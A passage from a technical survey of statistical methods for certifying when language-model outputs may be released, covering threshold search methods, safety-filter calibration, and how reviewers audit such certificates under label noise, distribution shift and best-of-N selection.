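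4. Test the pairs in this order on the second part, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure.
5. Deploy the certified pair that accepts the most outputs.

Suppose one pair accepts 60% of outputs with a 4% error rate, a second accepts 55% with 4.5%, and a third accepts 45% with 2%. The first pair accepts more outputs than the second and has a lower error rate, so the second can be discarded. The third stays because it has the lowest error rate.

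The test order is chosen using separate labels, so the tests form an ordinary fixed sequence. With confidence 1 − δ, every certified pair meets the error limit.

Sorting by p-value also keeps very strict thresholds from ending the sequence early. At a 5% limit, a pair that accepts 300 outputs with four errors has a p-value of 0.0007, so Pareto Testing would test it before a pair that accepts only 20 outputs, even if all 20 are right.

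With half the labels in each part, the margin is as wide as it would be with δ divided equally among 20 candidates. Dividing δ equally will therefore probably work better for a short list, and Pareto Testing for a long one. The pairs on the frontier also tend to look better than they are, because some of them reached it by luck on the first part. If one of these pairs comes early in the order and fails, the search ends.

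The 2022 experiments applied the method to BERT-base, a text model from 2018, to minimise its computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit. Three settings controlled how many words to drop from the text, how early to stop computing, and how many of the model's internal components to leave out. These settings gave 6,480 combinations, so dividing a 10% budget equally would have given each test about 0.0015%.

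On all five text classification tasks, Pareto Testing used the least computation of the methods with a guarantee. One competitor also ordered the combinations on separate data, but only by p-value. It chose settings that used more computation, because many combinations had similar accuracy but needed very different amounts of computation. Two searches that didn't correct for the number of candidates violated the accuracy limit more often than δ allowed. In a smaller experiment where the model could abstain, Pareto Testing found better trade-offs between computation and abstention than the same competitor.

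Pruning helps only if some combinations are clearly worse than others. *MultiRisk* points out that in its setting every combination of thresholds lies on the Pareto frontier, because loosening one filter always sends more outputs to the next. No combination can be pruned, so Pareto Testing has no advantage there over the general Learn then Test framework.

### Searching pairs of thresholds without an order

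*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) addresses a similar search without needing any order. Its method is for two-class decisions, such as allowing or blocking a prompt, and uses one score with two thresholds. The system chooses one class if the score is above the upper threshold and the other if it is below the lower threshold, and makes no decision in between.

The method sets a separate error limit for each true class. For instance, at most 10% of the decisions on harmful prompts may be wrong, and at most 10% of those on harmless prompts. The selective error over all decisions is then also at most 10%, because it is a weighted average of the two class error rates.

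For each pair of thresholds, the program counts the errors e and the correct decisions k in each class. It then computes

B = (1/α) ∫₀^α (r/α)^e · ((1 − r)/(1 − α))^k dr,

where α is the error limit. The expression inside the integral compares how well an error rate r explains the counts with how well α does, and B averages this over all rates below α. A large B is evidence that the true error is below the limit.

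Rava and Gang prove that in each class, a single random sequence bounds the value of B for every pair that breaks the limit. Such a pair can pass only if this sequence rises above the critical value. The probability of that covers all pairs at once, and a program can calculate it exactly. The number of pairs therefore doesn't affect the correction, but δ still has to cover both classes, so each gets about 2.5% when δ is 5%.

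Allowing the whole search requires modestly more decisions. At a 10% limit, a single preset pair passes in one class with 35 decisions and no errors. With the search, a pair needs at most 51 error-free decisions. Dividing the failure budget equally among 2,500 pairs would raise that number to 110.

Among the pairs that pass, the program takes the highest of the lower thresholds and the lowest of the upper thresholds. This gives the smallest possible gap between the two, and Rava and Gang prove that the resulting rule also passes.

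The simulations compared the method with two versions of Learn then Test, using a 10% limit for each class. One version used Holm's rule, and the other tested the pairs in an order taken from the training data. The table shows the average share of cases left undecided over 5,000 repetitions.

| Simulated data | Calibration labels | New method | Fixed sequence | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping bell curves | 1,000 | 42.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
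| Two rings, one just inside the other | 200 | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |

For the bell curves, the training data gave a reliable order for testing the pairs, and the fixed sequence did as well as the new method. For the rings, the score was harder to learn, and performance on the training data did not reliably predict which pairs would pass, so the sequence often stopped before it reached a useful pair. Pareto Testing uses separate data to choose its order, which makes it less vulnerable to overfitting, but an early failure also ends its search.

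The new method broke a limit in at most 0.54% of repetitions, far below the permitted 5%, so it leaves much of the budget unused. It also requires a single score, so a designer with several would first have to combine them.

### Bounds that hold at every threshold

A designer may want to see the results before choosing how strict to be. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound, at every threshold, on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. With confidence 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at once, so the designer can look at them and then pick any threshold.

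The method uses the p-values of conformal selection. A threshold t selects every new output with a p-value of at most t, so a smaller t is stricter. If the labels of the new outputs were known and used in the p-values, these ideal p-values would depend only on how the new outputs rank among the calibration outputs, and all rankings are equally likely. A computer can therefore simulate them with random numbers, whatever the model or score. Song and colleagues use the fact that the number of wrong outputs selected at t never exceeds the number of ideal p-values at or below t.

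With n calibration outputs and m new ones, one version works as follows:

1. Draw n + m random numbers between 0 and 1. Use the first n as calibration outputs and the rest as new ones, and compute the p-values.
2. For each t, let F(t) be the share of these p-values that are at most t. Record the largest value of (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t)).
3. Repeat this many times, and let T be the value that only a fraction δ of the recorded results exceed.
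4. Set G(t) = t + T√(t(1 − t)). The share of wrong outputs among those selected at t is at most m·G(t) divided by the number selected.

A small adjustment to T makes the guarantee exact for any number of simulations. This is an advantage over the bootstrap bounds that Sesia and Svetnik used for lung cancer patients, which are accurate only in large samples.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration outputs and 1,000 new ones, δ is 10%, and the designer considers a t of 2%. If the search for the largest value in step 2 leaves out the extreme 1% at each end, a normal approximation puts G at roughly 3.8%. If the threshold selects 500 outputs, at most 38 of them are wrong, or 7.6%. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the same approximation gives at most 28 wrong outputs, or 5.6%. The first limit is two percentage points higher because it lets the designer choose the threshold later.

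The method covers one score, which must come from separate training data. A designer with two scores could compute a curve for each at δ/2 and then pick any threshold on either. The union bound covers two curves, however many thresholds the designer examines. In the example, using δ/2 instead of δ would raise G from about 3.8% to 3.9%.

We can also adjust the shape of the curve. Dividing by √(t(1 − t)) makes the bound tight at small t, where the selected outputs are usually the best. Without this division, G is a straight line that is too high at strict thresholds.

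Song and colleagues tested the method on 30,060 pairs of drugs and biological targets, with the aim of selecting pairs that bind strongly. At a confidence of 90%, the bound stayed above the true share of errors at every threshold in 92 of 100 runs. They also simulated an analyst who starts with a tolerated error share of 5% and raises it in steps of five points until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The final tolerated share was often below the true share of errors, while the new bound stayed above it.

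This guarantee concerns the errors in one particular batch, which is what matters to a user who will act on a single list of selected outputs. Selective error, by contrast, is a long-run rate. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be conservative at any one threshold, so a designer who already knows which threshold to use should test only that one.

### Choosing among scores on the same data

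When labels are scarce, a designer may not want to set any aside for choosing a score. But Bai and Jin found that running conformal selection with each score and keeping the one that releases the most outputs drastically exceeded the permitted false discovery rate, because this favours scores that did well on the calibration set by chance.

Their method, Optimized Conformal Selection, makes the choice separately for each new output j:

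1. Treat j as one more wrong calibration output. Run conformal selection on the other new outputs with each score in turn, and count j itself as selected.
2. Choose the score that selects the most outputs, and call that number R.
3. Compute the usual p-value of j with this score. If it is at most q·R/m, j becomes a candidate for release.

Step 2 would choose the same score if j changed places with any wrong calibration output. So if j is wrong, the choice of score gives it no advantage over those outputs, and its p-value remains valid. If j is right, treating it as wrong does not weaken the guarantee, because releasing it would not be an error.

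Because R can differ between outputs, a final step removes some candidates. The program draws one random number ξ between 0 and 1 and finds the largest r for which at least r candidates have ξR ≤ r. It releases the candidates that satisfy ξR ≤ r for that value of r. Bai and Jin prove that the expected share of errors in the released group is at most q, for any number of scores and any sample size. They also show that with enough data, and under mild conditions, the method finds as many correct outputs as the score that selects the most.

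In eight simulated settings with 11 or 24 scores, the method found more good outputs than choosing a score at random or setting aside half of the calibration data to choose one. It also beat these alternatives on five collections of candidate drugs, with up to 17 models to choose from.

A second version of the method uses every labelled output for both training and calibration instead of splitting them. To score an output, the program trains a predictor on all the other outputs, treating the new ones as wrong because their true labels are unknown. Bai and Jin tried this on the X-ray reports, with 400 labelled images and 100 new ones. Conformal Alignment would use 250 of the labels for training and 150 for calibration. With each of three kinds of predictor, the version that used all 400 labels for both purposes found significantly more good reports at the same target.

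Adding calibration outputs matters most when q is small. With 150 calibration outputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/151, so at a q of 1% and 100 new outputs, the program must release either at least 67 outputs or none. With 400 calibration outputs, the smallest number it can release, other than none, falls to 25.

The second version takes more computation. With 400 labelled and 100 new outputs, it trains 500 predictors, or 1,500 if it also chooses among three kinds of predictor. This is still little computation when the predictors are simple, and the language model never needs retraining. In another run that trained 700 predictors, the program took under a minute with one kind and a few minutes with another.

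Both versions share the limits of Conformal Alignment. They work on batches and don't bound how often a particular batch exceeds q. They also don't produce a fixed rule that the designer could test separately, because whether the system releases an output depends on the rest of the batch.

### Setting filters in a fixed order

MultiRisk uses the order in which a system applies its filters to set several thresholds. Unlike with quality scores, a high score signals a problem. The first filter whose score is above its threshold determines what happens to the output. Each action has a loss, and the designer limits the average loss for each filter.

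The paper's example has two filters. The first measures how unsafe an answer is, and if the value is too high, the system refuses to answer. The second measures how little variety there is in the output, and if there is too little, the system generates a new one. Let S₁ and S₂ be the scores, λ₁ and λ₂ the thresholds, C₁ and C₂ the costs of the two actions, and β₁ and β₂ the limits. The designer wants as few outputs as possible to pass both filters unchanged, subject to

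C₁ · P(S₁ > λ₁) ≤ β₁

C₂ · P(S₁ ≤ λ₁ and S₂ > λ₂) ≤ β₂.

The first condition involves only λ₁. Lowering λ₁ makes the first filter act more often, so the best choice is the lowest value that still meets the limit. Once λ₁ is fixed, the same reasoning gives λ₂. The program finds each threshold in one pass without comparing a grid of pairs, so it needs no correction for multiple tests.

The next output's loss is unknown, so the program adds one output with the highest possible loss to the calibration data. Suppose there are 500 calibration outputs, a refusal has a loss of 1, generating a new output has a loss of 0.5, and both limits are 10%. Counting the added output, the first filter may act on 49 outputs, because 50/501 is just under 10%. The second may act on 99 of the remaining 451, because 0.5 × 100/501 also equals 50/501. If losses vary between outputs, the program also sets the second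 threshold as if the first filter let slightly more outputs through.

MultiRisk guarantees that each filter's expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, is within its limit. In the example, the true refusal rate would be above 10% for nearly half of all calibration sets, usually by about one percentage point. Learn then Test instead guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the limits hold. With 50 values for each threshold, δ at 5% and equal shares, it would let the first filter act on only 24 of the 500 outputs. Much of MultiRisk's advantage therefore comes from its weaker guarantee.

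The experiment used 1,000 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying harmful answers, half for calibration and half for testing. A version of Alpaca-7B wrote the answers. Two filters used the probabilities that another model, Llama Guard 3, assigned to different kinds of harmful content. The third used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own text. All three filters led to the same refusal, with a penalty based on how unhelpful a reward model rated it. The researchers varied one limit at a time from 10% to 50% of the highest penalty and averaged the results over ten random splits.

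MultiRisk kept the risk for each filter close to its limit. Total unhelpfulness among the answers that passed was lower than with any of three versions of Learn then Test, which used the Bonferroni correction. This total counts only answers that pass, so it falls when the filters act more often. That put Learn then Test at a disadvantage, because its cautious thresholds made the filters act less often. A simpler version of MultiRisk, without the allowance for the next output, did almost as well here, but the paper shows that this version can far exceed the limits in other cases.

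None of these limits bounds selective error. If the safety score were random numbers, the first filter would still refuse about 10% of prompts and meet its limit, but the answers that passed would be as harmful as before. The designer can limit how many right answers the system loses by defining the cost to count only those that a filter withholds. To bound the errors among released answers, the designer would have to run the binomial test on the finished rule with fresh labels. MultiRisk produces fixed thresholds, so one test at the full δ is enough.

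### Matching the method to the labels and the guarantee

The first two label counts in the table assume that the error limit and δ are both 5%, and that the rule accepts 60% of outputs, with a true error rate of 3% among those it accepts. Such a rule needs about 630 accepted calibration outputs for an 80% chance of passing a single test. The other counts are rough guides based on the examples and experiments. A designer who needs confidence 1 − δ but has fewer labels than the first row requires should usually calibrate only the best single score.

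| Method | Labelled outputs | Scores | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learned score | about 1,300, with a fifth for fitting | many, each adding some evidence | selective error within the limit, with confidence 1 − δ |
| Pareto Testing | about 2,100, with half for finding the order | two or three, with well over 20 threshold combinations | the same, possibly for several limits at once |
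| Bounds at every threshold | about 1,000, plus a batch of new outputs | one or two, trained on other data | share of errors in this batch, with confidence 1 − δ, for a threshold chosen afterwards |
| Optimized Conformal Selection | a few hundred, plus a batch of new outputs | several, with no clear favourite | expected share of errors in a batch |
| MultiRisk | a few hundred | several filters in a fixed order | expected cost of each filter |

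## Checking a finished rule and recognising when its guarantee fails

A reviewer can check another team's certificate by arithmetic if the team kept a complete record of its search. The reviewer usually needs new labels to check whether the certificate still applies to the system's current outputs.

### What the record must contain

The reviewer needs to see:

- every candidate rule the team could have deployed, including any scores and thresholds it tried and dropped
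- the error limit ε, the confidence budget δ, each candidate's share of δ, any testing order, and the dates on which the team fixed them
- which labelled outputs the team used to train the scores, choose the candidates and calibrate
- the definition of an error, and who or what applied it
- the model version, prompt and settings that produced the outputs
- for each candidate tested, the number of calibration outputs it accepted and the number of errors among them.

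Suppose ε is 5%, δ is 2%, and the winning rule accepted 1,000 calibration outputs with 30 errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 30 or fewer errors would be 0.13%. If the team listed ten candidates with equal shares of δ, each was tested at the 0.2% level, and the rule passes. If the team also tried 30 thresholds on another score and dropped them, there were 40 candidates at 0.05% each, and the rule fails because that level allows at most 28 errors. A reviewer who sees only the winner's counts cannot tell which case applies.

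The dates matter because the shares protect users only if the team set them without looking at the labels. Wang and colleagues also require the model, the score and the candidate list to be independent of the labels used in the test.

### Repeating the calibration on random splits

Researchers often check a procedure by repeating it on many random splits of a pool of labelled outputs. For each split, they run the whole calibration on one part and note whether the error on accepted outputs in the other part exceeds ε. Lee and colleagues used 100 splits to check their two-score procedure, with δ set to 2%.

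At that δ, a valid procedure may certify a rule that breaks the limit in about two of 100 independent calibrations. By chance, a procedure that fails exactly 2% of the time will produce five or more violations in about 5% of audits of that size. Seeing no violations is also only weak evidence that the procedure is valid, since one that fails 3% of the time will show none in about one audit in 20.

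Calibrations on different random splits of one pool are not independent. Lee and colleagues put 80% of their labelled answers in each calibration set, so any two sets had about 80% of their answers in common. If the pool is unusual, every split is affected.

The two parts of a split also depend on each other. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 outputs in the pool, 88 of them wrong, and a split puts 500 of the accepted outputs in each half. If 37 of the errors land in the calibration half, the threshold passes a 10% limit with δ at 5%. The other 51 errors are then in the test half, giving a test error of 10.2%, which looks like a violation although the error rate in the whole pool is 8.8%.

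Small test sets add more noise. The table shows how often a rule's test error exceeds a 5% limit.

| True selective error | 200 accepted test outputs | 2,000 accepted test outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 1% |
| 6% | 66% | 97% |

Suppose 100 independent calibrations certify 98 rules with a true error of 4% and two with a true error of 6%, which is what a δ of 2% permits. With 200 accepted test outputs per rule, about 19 rules will exceed the error limit in testing, and about 18 of those will be false alarms. Each of the two bad rules also has a one-in-three chance of staying within the limit. With 2,000 accepted test outputs per rule, about three rules will exceed the limit, including the two bad ones.

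These effects help to explain a result from Salem and colleagues, whose basic method exceeded its 10% limit in 11% of 500 splits, although δ was 5%. They attribute this to a loose bound from the small calibration set, but a loose bound should make violations rarer. Each test half had only about 500 accepted questions, and the method tried 100 thresholds at the full δ without correcting for multiple tests. In an earlier version with 50 splits, a Llama model appeared to break the limit in 24% of splits with compressed 8-bit weights and 8% at full precision. With 500 splits, the rates were 11% and 9%.

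A rule can also pass an audit too easily. For GPT-3.5, the test error of Lee and colleagues' procedure was so far below the limit that the audit provides little evidence about whether their label-guided threshold search divides δ correctly.

To judge one finished rule, the reviewer can label a fresh sample of accepted outputs. With 200 outputs and a 5% limit, 11 errors exceed the limit but could easily be due to chance. The reviewer needs at least 16 errors to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is above 5%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that even a confirmed violation does not contradict a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets.

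### Procedures that seldom certify anything

A calibration that certifies no rule cannot break the error limit, so a procedure can keep its failure probability within δ by rarely certifying anything. If it certifies a rule with probability P, up to δ/P of its certificates can be wrong. With δ at 10%, half of the certificates could be wrong if P is 20%, and all of them could be wrong if P is at or below δ.

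*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) measured this with simulated scores, where the true error is known. In one setting, the model was wrong on 22% of problems, the limit was half of that, and there were 78 calibration problems. The procedure, which tested up to 20 thresholds with a union bound, certified a rule in only 0.4% of calibrations, but 69% of those rules broke the limit. Most failures in the simulations were mild, with a median error 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms.

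The same procedure also certified few rules for real models. Balaji tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using three scores and 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. With the limit set at three quarters of each model's error rate, the procedure certified a rule in 10% of calibrations on average. The rate was no higher than δ, set at 10%, for 15 of the 21 model-score pairs. A fixed sequence that began at a threshold accepting enough outputs raised the average to 28% and reduced the number of pairs at or below δ to four.

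A reviewer should therefore ask how many calibrations produced a rule, and count violations separately among those calibrations. Averages over all calibrations can also mislead when comparing methods. For example, Wang and colleagues' new method tied with equal shares in three comparisons, but in all three both methods accepted nothing.

### Changes made after seeing the results

If a candidate rule is dated later than the calibration results, its guarantee may not hold. Suppose all ten of a team's rules fail, and the team then adds an eleventh and tests it on the same labels. Whether a share of δ can cover this test depends on what the team had learned from those labels before it added the rule.

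If the team learned only that all ten rules had failed, it would have added the same eleventh rule after any calibration set on which they failed. The eleventh rule therefore counts as one more fixed candidate. The union bound covers it if the team reserved part of the failure budget for it beforehand, for example by splitting 4% among the first ten and keeping 1% for later.

If the team looked at which outputs were wrong and designed a new score to reject them, the new rule is fitted to those particular errors, so its error count on the same labels will be too low. Reserving a share of the failure budget does not correct for this. The team needs fresh labelled outputs, and because this is a second attempt, it should run the new test at the reserved 1%. With a 5% limit on the error rate, passing the test requires at least 90 accepted outputs with no errors.

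*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) makes a similar distinction for systems that apply several filters in turn. Reusing calibration cases can remain valid if every score is fixed and the procedure carefully counts the cases that pass each filter, but it can fail if someone fits a later score to cases already seen.

Using separate data for each step can have little effect on the acceptance rate. Salem and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty and calibrated a threshold for each group, then calibrated a general threshold for questions that no group threshold accepted. Using separate calibration sets lowered the acceptance rate by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with reusing one set. The researchers found no significant difference in safety over 200 trials, but only the thresholds depended on the reused labels. Reusing labels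 is more dangerous when the score itself was designed around known errors.

### Correctness labels from a model

Teams often use a language model as a judge of which outputs are wrong. The binomial test then bounds the rate at which the judge finds errors, which can be well below the true rate. Lee and colleagues' analysis of pseudo-labels leads to a simple correction. Among accepted outputs,

true error rate ≤ (share judged wrong) + (share wrong but judged right).

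People can estimate the second share by checking a random sample of accepted outputs.

Suppose a fixed rule has a 10% limit, with δ at 5% split equally between the two shares. The judge labels 5,000 accepted outputs and marks 350 as wrong, which gives an upper bound of 7.7%. People check 300 of the 5,000 and find one error that the judge missed, which gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The total is about 9.6%, so the rule passes. If they had found five missed errors, the total would have been 11.6% and the rule would have failed.

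Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the limit instead. They use a small human-labelled set to estimate h, the share of wrong outputs that the judge marks as wrong, and f, the share of right outputs that it marks as wrong. If the true error rate were exactly ε, the judge would mark a share

b = f + (h − f)·ε

of the outputs as wrong. The rule passes if the observed share is below b by at least

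z(δ) · √( b(1 − b)/N + ε²·h(1 − h)/n₁ + (1 − ε)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

where N is the number of judge-labelled outputs, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the human-labelled set. The last two terms allow for uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose the limit is 10% and there are 5,000 judge labels and 400 human labels, 40 of them "wrong". If h is 90% and f is 5%, then b is 13.5%, and the rule passes if the judge marks fewer than 11.5% of outputs as wrong, which corresponds to a true error of 7.6%. Testing with the 400 human labels alone would allow an observed error of about 7.5%, so this judge adds almost nothing. With a better judge, with h at 98% and f at 1%, a rule with a true error of up to 8.8% could pass. Feng and colleagues likewise find that their test has more power than a test using human labels alone only when the judge is good enough. The formula uses a normal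 approximation, so it is least reliable when the human-labelled set contains few wrong outputs.

To apply this method to an acceptance rule, the team has to measure h and f on accepted outputs, because a judge may catch obvious mistakes but miss the convincing ones that get high scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same judge error estimates for several models without justification.

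Labelling errors can make a rule stricter or more lenient, depending on their direction. Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of their calibration labels at random, and the acceptance rate fell from 84.9% to 56.6% without any violations. Most accepted answers are right, so random flips mostly mark right answers as wrong, which makes the rule stricter. A judge can make the opposite error and mark wrong answers as right. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples of accepted and rejected answers in a judge's instructions while the judge assessed the same answers. When most examples were acceptances, measured accuracy on one set of video questions rose by 26.8 percentage points. An equal imbalance toward rejections had no such effect.

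Rules chosen using overly strict labels reject too many correct answers. In a pilot for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), researchers chose rules using labels that marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the reference. They then had people label 180 held-out answers. At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than selecting by the model's own stated confidence, and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones.

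In both cases, a reviewer can find the problem by having people relabel a random sample of accepted and withheld outputs. The sample must be random because one judge may repeatedly fail on the same kind of output, and several judges may share that failure. In simulations from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. The method's estimates remained valid because they relied on randomly chosen human checks.

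### A changed mix of inputs

If the mix of inputs changes after calibration, the old bound still gives some information as long as the change is limited. Suppose no output, right or wrong, becomes more than B times as common among the accepted outputs as before. Then the wrong ones together are at most B times as common, so

new selective error ≤ B × (old selective error).

A rule certified at 3% could have an error rate of up to 6% when B is 2. To guarantee 5% after such a change, the team must certify the rule at 2.5%, which raises the minimum number of error-free outputs from 59 to 119 when δ is 5%. If B instead limits how much more common an output becomes among all outputs, the team must also multiply the bound by the old acceptance rate divided by the new one.

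Reweighting is more precise if the team knows how the mix has changed. Each calibration output gets a weight equal to how much more common such outputs are now. Suppose a rule accepted 400 easy questions with four errors and 100 hard ones with ten, an error rate of 2.8%. If half of the accepted questions are now hard, each easy one gets a weight of 0.625 and each hard one a weight of 2.5. The reweighted error rate is

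(4 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5) / 500 = 5.5%.

The general bound with B at 2.5 gives 7.0%. Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because fewer outputs carry most of the weight. The 500 outputs are equivalent, by a standard measure, to about 320 equally weighted ones. The plain binomial bound no longer applies, so the team also needs a test designed for weighted data.

Estimating the weights adds further error. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, tested methods in 1,024 simulated settings where the system had to keep its error low and answer a minimum share of questions. With exact weights, their method certified a rule in 583 settings and never violated either requirement. With estimated weights, it certified a rule in only eight, again without a violation. A plug-in method without a guarantee showed clear violations in 662 settings. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia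 passages to questions about news articles, their method certified no rule.

Reweighting also assumes that each kind of input is as likely to produce an error as before. If a model update makes hard questions more error-prone, the team may not be able to detect the change from unlabelled inputs and needs a new labelled sample.

Even a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions can invalidate an ordinary certificate. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded its 10% limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. Their first definition of difficulty used the same score as the acceptance rule, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score to define difficulty, the figures were 31% and 36%. Separate thresholds for the three groups reduced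 them to 2% for both models.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect. Asking Qwen3-4B to reason step by step raised its selective error to 20.3% when the threshold had been calibrated on the standard prompt. Recalibration lowered the error to 6.7% but also cut the acceptance rate from 67.4% to 36.0%.

Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on mathematics problems to six other sets of questions, including science and common sense. The average error exceeded the limit in 40 of the 72 combinations of model, question set and score. In all 40, the model's overall error rate on the new questions was also above the limit. The median error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the model's overall error rate, so the rules were barely better than accepting everything. Li and colleagues' double-scoring thresholds for images also became much less useful on new data.

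A reviewer can see some changes without labels. The step-by-step prompt lowered the acceptance rate from 86.9% to 67.4% before any recalibration, which should have prompted a check. The error can change even when the acceptance rate is steady, so the team should also keep labelling a random sample of accepted outputs.

### Outputs chosen for their high scores

Many systems generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. A threshold calibrated on single answers may then be unsafe, because each extra answer is another chance for a wrong one to score well.

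Suppose 80 of 100 questions are easy, and each sampled answer to them is right and has a 90% chance of passing the threshold. The other 20 are hard, and each answer to them is wrong and has a 5% chance of passing. With one answer per question, the rule accepts about 72 right answers and one wrong one, an error rate of 1.4%. If the system keeps the highest-scoring of 32 answers, the rule accepts nearly all 80 right answers, but each hard question has an 81% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. The rule therefore accepts about 16 wrong answers, an error rate of 17%.

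A second score helps only if wrong answers that pass the first seldom pass the second. If each score independently passes 5% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one of the 32 wrong answers passes both is 8%. If both scores pass the same wrong answers, the chance is 81%, the same as with one score. Selecting or training on both scores makes wrong answers that pass both more likely to reach users, because it favours answers that score well on both.

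A measurement in *StartLux-Decision* (2026) helps to explain the effect. Responses that a verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right 98.3% of the time when competing answers to the same question also scored well, but only 75.6% of the time when those answers scored poorly. Choosing the top answer gives hard questions more chances to produce a response with such a score.

Balaji tested the effect on acceptance rules with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. For each of 1,000 random splits of the problems, he calibrated thresholds on single answers to one half, then applied them to the best of up to 32 answers to each problem in the other half. The table gives the selective error as a multiple of the limit, which was about 10% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe reads the model's internal activations.

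| Model and score | One answer | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

These figures cover only the splits that certified a rule, 3% to 14% of the total. Across all splits, the test error exceeded the limit at most 5.6% of the time, within the δ of 10%, so a repeated-split audit would have missed the problem.

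The remedy is to calibrate on outputs that have gone through the same selection as the ones users will see. This restored the guarantee in Balaji's tests, but the acceptance rate fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four cases. The rate rose from 9% to 22% in the fourth case, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, because choosing the best answer had lowered the model's own error rate to 12%.

Training a model to score highly changes its outputs in a similar way. A warning sign is that scores and acceptance rates rise while accuracy on human-labelled outputs stays flat or falls. The team should finish training and freeze the model and the selection step before collecting the calibration set. If the model keeps learning after release, each update can shift the outputs again. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) develops a method for this case that accounts for the shift and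 adjusts how the model chooses its actions.
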